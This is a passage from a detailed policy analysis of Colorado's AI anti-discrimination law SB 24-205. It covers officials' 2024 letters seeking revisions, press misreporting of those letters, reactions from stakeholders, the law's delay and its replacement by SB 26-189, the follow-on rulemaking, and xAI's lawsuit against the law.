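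Rodriguez's signature was the main political change. In the spring he had refused to replace his bill with a task force. On 4 June he was still praising the law's passage in *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (Manny for Colorado, 2024), a press release on the website of his House co-sponsor, Manny Rutinel, but nine days later he agreed to revise the law.

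Rodriguez conceded a lot by signing the letter. He had described "accountability, assessments, and disclosures" as the base of the bill, and the letter proposed to move away from disclosure and spare smaller deployers. But his signature made a revision more likely, because Polis could only ask legislators for amendments, while Rodriguez, as Senate majority leader, could introduce them and gather votes. The two House sponsors did not sign. Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026) reported that Rodriguez later sponsored the bill that replaced the law.

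Denver's mayor, Mike Johnston, signed the letter after the Sun first published its story. He had no vote on state law, but his support showed that the capital's government shared the worry about its technology sector.

### How the press reported the letter

The Sun gave the fullest account, naming all three original signers and describing most of the proposed changes. But it reported that the officials had acknowledged that the law needed "additional clarity" and "improvements". Only "improvements" refers to the law. The officials were introducing their plans to work with industry and others on changes, and offered "additional clarity" about those plans. The Sun misreported this as an admission that the law was unclear. Hogan Lovells made the same mistake the following week, with the same two quotations in the same order, and may have copied it from the Sun.

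The Sun also wrote that consumers would have a right to appeal "only" to the attorney general. The word "only" is not in the letter, but it is a fair reading, and it makes clearer than the officials did that consumers could no longer appeal to the company.

Colorado Politics quoted the letter accurately but misdescribed the law. It listed the risk-management policy, impact assessment and consumer notice as duties of developers, but the act assigned all three to deployers. A reader would have concluded that the law already focused on developers and could not have seen what the officials wanted to change. The article also said SB 24-205 created the AI task force, but a separate bill did.

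Several later accounts gave Polis too much of the credit. Axios' *Colorado's AI bill in national spotlight*, from August 2024, described a letter that he "authored", joined by Weiser, and did not mention that Rodriguez had also signed it. The law firm Orrick's guide, *Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), named only Polis. The public radio report attributed the focus on developers to him alone and mixed it with his May objection about intent, as if both came from one list. Readers of these accounts would not have learned that Rodriguez, the law's author, had agreed to change it.

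Axios also wrote in 2024 that the state would "overhaul" the law. That is stronger than the officials' "revise", but defensible because the changes they listed were extensive. Axios' *Colorado debates AI law ahead of special session* (2025) named all three signers but said they would "consider changes", which understated their commitment to a process of revision.

### The reactions

Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who had called the bill about as good as he could hope for, told the Sun that the proposed changes "would completely neuter the law" and predicted that labor and consumer groups would strongly oppose them. "Completely" is an exaggeration, since the duty of reasonable care and the attorney general's powers could have survived. But he was close to right about the effect on rejected loan applicants. Depending on how broadly legislators applied the proposals,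 applicants might have lost the notice that software had scored them, the explanation of the refusal and the appeal to the lender. They could not sue under the act, so they would have had to suspect discrimination without that information and persuade the attorney general to investigate.

Scherer also objected that the officials had proposed these changes before the task force, which included labor and consumer representatives, had met. It was due to hold its first meeting in September and make recommendations in February. The officials wrote that their talks would "complement" its work. But Weiser had a seat on the task force, according to Covington & Burling, and he had publicly committed himself to five areas of change before it met.

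The Consumer Technology Association, which had wanted a veto, thought the letter did not go far enough. Its spokesman, Doug Johnson, told Colorado Politics that the group looked forward to working with policymakers "on repealing SB 205", which the officials had not offered to do. He argued for lighter, national rules and said that existing civil-rights and consumer laws already applied to automated systems. Caruso, by contrast, called the letter a first step and wanted technology leaders to help prepare an amended version of the law for the next session.

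Rodriguez did not respond when the Sun asked him for comment the day after the letter came out. That August he defended the law at a conference of state legislators in Louisville, Kentucky, where lawmakers from other states were considering it as a model. "The first one through the glass ceiling is the hardest," he told Axios. He was still willing to explore changes before 2026.

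## What became of the two letters' requests, 2025 to 2026

Champoux (2024) presented *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* to the legislature's AI task force on 20 December 2024 on behalf of the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. The presentation began with the June letter from Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez, and some of the proposals followed the letter closely. The groups wanted a tighter definition of a high-risk system and wanted to replace the applicant's appeal with a chance to report concerns to the attorney general.

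They also wanted changes the three officials had not offered, including a new definition of algorithmic discrimination and limits on the attorney general's rulemaking power. Exceptions for small businesses appeared only among ideas needing "further review". None of the main proposals would have moved duties from deployers to developers, perhaps because many technology companies are developers themselves.

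Thirteen labor and consumer groups, including the ACLU of Colorado and Consumer Reports, argued the opposite in the *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*. They answered Polis's May objection by saying that the Supreme Court had ruled fifty years earlier that discrimination does not require intent, apparently a reference to the Griggs job-discrimination case. The groups thought the act was too lenient because it only required companies to take care.

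The coalition's strongest argument was about which systems the law should cover. New York City's law on hiring software applied only where the software effectively replaced human judgment, so employers could decide that they were exempt. Researchers found that companies had almost entirely ignored the law. Applicants who don't know that software scored them cannot dispute an employer's claim to be exempt. The coalition warned that if legislators reopened the compromises of 2024, it would push for its own changes, including a right for consumers to sue.

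### Two attempts at delay

In spring 2025, legislators tried to revise the act with Senate Bill 25-318. According to Reason Foundation, the bill would have narrowed the definition of algorithmic discrimination, removed some reporting and compliance duties, and exempted small businesses under investment and revenue limits like those Weiser suggested in his testimony. It would also have moved the act's start date to 2027. The bill was close to the June plan but also changed the discrimination standard. Legislators shelved it in May.

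On 5 May 2025 Polis and Weiser sent the legislature a letter asking it to "delay implementation of SB 24-205 until January 2027", as xAI quotes it, while interested parties worked out a solution. Denver Mayor Mike Johnston, U.S. Senator Michael Bennet and U.S. Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen also signed. Rodriguez, who had signed the June 2024 letter, is not among the six signers xAI lists. The regular session ended without a delay.

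Polis called a special session by executive order on 6 August 2025, partly to deal with the AI law. Legislators passed SB 25B-004 (Braidwood, 2026), which delayed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026 but did not change its duties. Woodruff (2026) wrote that the signers of the May 2025 letter had successfully pressed for a delay. They had asked for eleven months, and the bill gave them five.

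### The replacement law

That autumn Polis set up a working group. Its members ranged from large technology firms to the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition, and they negotiated for six months, as The Sum & Substance (TSS Colorado) reported in *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law* (2026).

Polis published the group's framework in March 2026. It replaced bias audits and detailed plans for reducing risk with notices to consumers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). It also proposed holding developers liable for discriminatory results when deployers used their software as designed, and deployers liable when they altered it or used it differently.

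Two weeks before the session ended, nobody had introduced a bill. Brianna Titone called this "par for the course" for a complex subject. Rodriguez then sponsored SB 26-189, which passed the two chambers by a combined 91 to 7, compared with 69 to 29 in the final votes on the 2024 act. Polis signed it on 14 May, the day after adjournment.

Rodriguez told reporters that the new bill was one "nobody's thrilled with but that everyone can live with" and, according to CBS News, described his 2024 law as "pretty aggressive". Some who voted for the new bill thought it too weak. Representative Javier Mabrey said that "some regulation is better than none" but that Coloradans deserved much stronger protection (The Center Square, *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation*, 2026). Polis called the new law "a model for the rest of the country". He had been less favorable to state regulation two years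 earlier.

The new law has no duty of reasonable care, mandatory risk-management program or impact assessments, as the law firm Davis Polk (2026) noted. It also drops the term "algorithmic discrimination". The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) instead regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that someone uses in a decision about a person. Its main duties apply when the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, which means that it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome.

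The Denver lender's scoring software would still be covered if a loan officer made the final decision, as long as the score affected that decision. The lender must post a clear notice that it uses such software. If it refuses a loan, it has thirty days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language and to explain the applicant's rights. If the applicant asks, the lender must explain how to correct wrong personal data, such as an income figure, but the applicant has no right to correct the score itself.

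The applicant can also ask for a human review without alleging discrimination. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence and "not default to the system output". But the lender has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 act required human review where technically feasible, so the new wording gives a company more room to refuse because of cost.

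Michelle Daily, an attorney and veterinarian looking for a third career at 60, testified at the bill's first hearing that she had applied for scientific-writing jobs and got no interviews. A career coach later told her that AI programs were rejecting her for having too much experience and an unusual range of degrees. Daily said the bill was "not ideal" but would have made a difference in her case because it let people request human review. The bill's notices would also matter, since she had learned of the software only by chance.

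The software's maker must tell the lender the intended uses, the known limitations, the categories of training data and any material updates. If the software contributes to unlawful discrimination, a court divides fault between maker and lender under existing discrimination law. The maker is liable only if the lender used the software in a way the maker intended, marketed or contracted for. Contract terms are generally void if they shift liability for a company's own discriminatory acts to the other party, which protects small buyers who might otherwise have to accept a large vendor's terms.

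Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a company sixty days to cure a violation if he thinks a cure is possible, but not if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Weiser warned in 2025 that policing deployers would be a massive task. Legislators gave his department $46,190 for the first fiscal year, half of which falls before the law takes effect, and assumed it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

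### The rules still to be settled

The act requires Weiser to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on what a company must disclose after an adverse decision and on the rights to correction and review. It also lets him clarify what "materially influence" means. His department filed a draft on 11 August 2026, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026). Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots* reported that the draft offered two possible standards for material influence.

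The department chose the second option in an interim draft of 6 October. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) supported that choice in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* but objected to a presumption attached to it. If the loan officer saw an applicant's score and the decision was consistent with it, the department would presume that the score materially influenced the decision. The lender could rebut this, for instance by showing that the officer had independently reviewed substantial information.

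Crenshaw argued that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because an officer can reach the same answer as the software for different reasons. That can happen, but the lender has the records of how its officer decided. If the state first had to prove that the software influenced the decision, companies could avoid the law by calling every score advisory, as the coalition had warned employers might do under New York's law.

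The interim draft would also make the lender name the particular data brokers, courts or employers that supplied an applicant's data, and give her the score on request. The Chamber wanted companies to disclose only categories of sources, and to keep scores private because people might use them to work out how a model operates. The statute gives the department some support on sources, since it lists "types, categories, and sources" of personal data separately, but it doesn't say that companies must name each source.

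Businesses also asked for more time. The department kept the 1 January start and said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw pointed out that such a statement does not bind the attorney general later. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months after the final rules, and technology and banking groups raised the same concern at the 26 October hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The privacy group EPIC, with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, asked for stronger rules.

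Davis Polk wrote that the law would start on 1 January 2027 if Weiser finished the rules in time, but the act's effective-date clause doesn't contain that condition. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, was still telling companies to prepare for 1 January.

### Polis and Weiser on federal preemption

Across the two letters, Polis and Weiser had both complained of a patchwork of state laws, but in 2025 they disagreed about what Congress should do. That spring a U.S. House committee proposed a moratorium on state AI regulation. When Reason Foundation asked about it, Polis's office said he supported "pre-empting state law for several years" so that Congress could write a national policy, which meant he was willing to suspend Colorado's law before anything had replaced it.

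In late 2025, Weiser opposed a broad moratorium in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, warning that it would leave people exposed to harms such as chatbots that encourage self-harm. He would accept federal preemption in most areas if Congress first set strong standards and let state attorneys general enforce them. He also said the Trump administration's draft plan to withhold funds from Colorado over its AI law was unlawful and promised to fight it in court, but conceded that the AI law had "much room for improvement".

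President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that criticized SB 24-205 by name, set up a task force to sue over state AI laws, and called on Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The White House followed with a legislative framework on 20 March 2026. Congress had enacted none of the proposed national frameworks by 9 April, according to xAI, and state rules were still going ahead in late November.

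California's rules for automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027, but Zweifel-Keegan explains that they apply only where software substantially replaces human judgment. A loan officer who understood the score, weighed the other evidence and had authority to reject the score could keep the software outside California's rules. The Denver lender would still have to comply with Colorado's law if the score affected the result. California also excludes many smaller companies, while Colorado's law applies regardless of size.

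### How xAI used the letters in court

On 9 April 2026 xAI sued Weiser in federal court to block SB 24-205. The company argued that the act would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to change what its chatbot Grok expresses, and would regulate conduct outside Colorado. It also argued that key terms were unconstitutionally vague and that the act denied equal protection by forbidding some discrimination while exempting efforts to promote diversity.

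In its complaint, xAI cites Polis's May statement as evidence that the act was "legally suspect from the outset", then the June letter and the May 2025 request for delay. Later in the complaint, it asserts that Polis and Weiser had "publicly (and repeatedly) acknowledged" that the act was "fundamentally flawed".

The officials had said that the law needed changing, not that it was unconstitutional. In the passages xAI quotes, Polis worried about innovation and competition, and the three officials promised to revise the law and reduce its unintended consequences. Neither the published parts of the May statement nor the five areas of revision in the June letter include an objection to the diversity exclusion, which xAI calls part of the act's "most obvious constitutional defect". A law can be costly or badly designed without violating the Constitution, and Weiser's letter to Congress shows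 that he could want the law amended and still defend it.

Some of the officials' complaints overlap with xAI's claims. Polis's argument against a patchwork of state laws resembles xAI's claim that the act burdens interstate commerce. The plan to refine the act's definitions could support a claim that they were vague, but the officials wanted narrower definitions, and a broad definition can still be clear. The letters would have helped xAI more in arguing for a temporary suspension of the law, because Colorado could hardly call immediate enforcement urgent after its governor and attorney general had asked for a delay.

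The letters are also poor evidence of what legislators intended. Polis wrote his statement after both chambers had voted, and he was criticizing their choices rather than explaining them. Rodriguez's signature gives the June letter a little more weight because he wrote the bill, but he was one of a hundred legislators and was describing changes he wanted to make to it.

The Justice Department moved to intervene on xAI's side on 24 April. It argued that the act violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity (Justice Department, 2026). The first argument resembles Polis's objection to regulating results "regardless of intent". Polis had called such regulation a departure from usual practice and asked legislators to reconsider it, but he had not called it unconstitutional.

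Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department then jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines because legislators might replace the act. On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung barred enforcement until the court ruled on a new request from xAI for an injunction. xAI had 28 days after final rules or a replacement law to file that request or an amended complaint, if necessary, Bloomberg Government reported. The order did not decide whether the act was constitutional.

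SB 26-189, the replacement Polis signed, does not repeal the old provisions until 1 January 2027. On paper, this left the old law in effect for six months after its postponed start. Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and the court's order shielded companies from penalties.

Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the case would continue on 8 October, with enforcement still suspended. The new law removes most of what xAI challenged, including the duty of care and the diversity exclusion. It also excludes general chatbots that are not marketed or intended for consequential decisions and whose terms of use prohibit that use. Grok could be excluded, although xAI argued in its complaint that customers rely on it for such decisions. To continue the case against the new law, xAI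 would need different arguments, probably about the remaining notice and documentation requirements.

### The requests and the new law

The table compares the main requests in the two letters with the text of SB 26-189. The new law meets some of the requests marked "partly met" much more fully than others. For example, it grants much of what the officials wanted on disclosure but little of what they wanted for the smallest deployers, whom the 2024 act had already exempted from most of the paperwork.

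| Request | What SB 26-189 does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Intent:** reconsider regulating results "regardless of intent" (May) | Drops the duty to guard against algorithmic discrimination, but leaves existing discrimination laws in place, including those that don't require intent | Partly met |
| **Separate rules for AI:** consider the effect of an anti-discrimination framework for AI only (May) | Creates no separate discrimination standard for AI; divides fault between companies under existing law | Met |
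| **Scope:** limit the law to the most high-risk systems (June) | Excludes more tools, legal services and much of health care, but still covers scores that affect a human's decision | Partly met |
| **Small deployers:** focus on developers instead of smaller companies using bought-in AI (June) | Ends risk programs and impact assessments for everyone, but has no small-business exemption and leaves notices and reviews to deployers | Partly met |
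| **Disclosure:** replace proactive disclosure with investigation after the fact (June) | Ends mandatory reports of discrimination to the attorney general, but keeps advance notices, explanations after a refusal and developers' documentation | Partly met |
| **Appeal:** send consumers' appeals to the attorney general (June) | Keeps human review by the company, where commercially reasonable | Not met |
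| **Federal alignment:** match federal measures and other technology states (June) | Accepts federal credit notices that also meet Colorado's requirements, but sets a broader threshold than California's | Partly met |
| **Federal preemption:** have national rules override state ones (May) | Cannot provide this; only federal law can, and Congress has not passed one | Not met |
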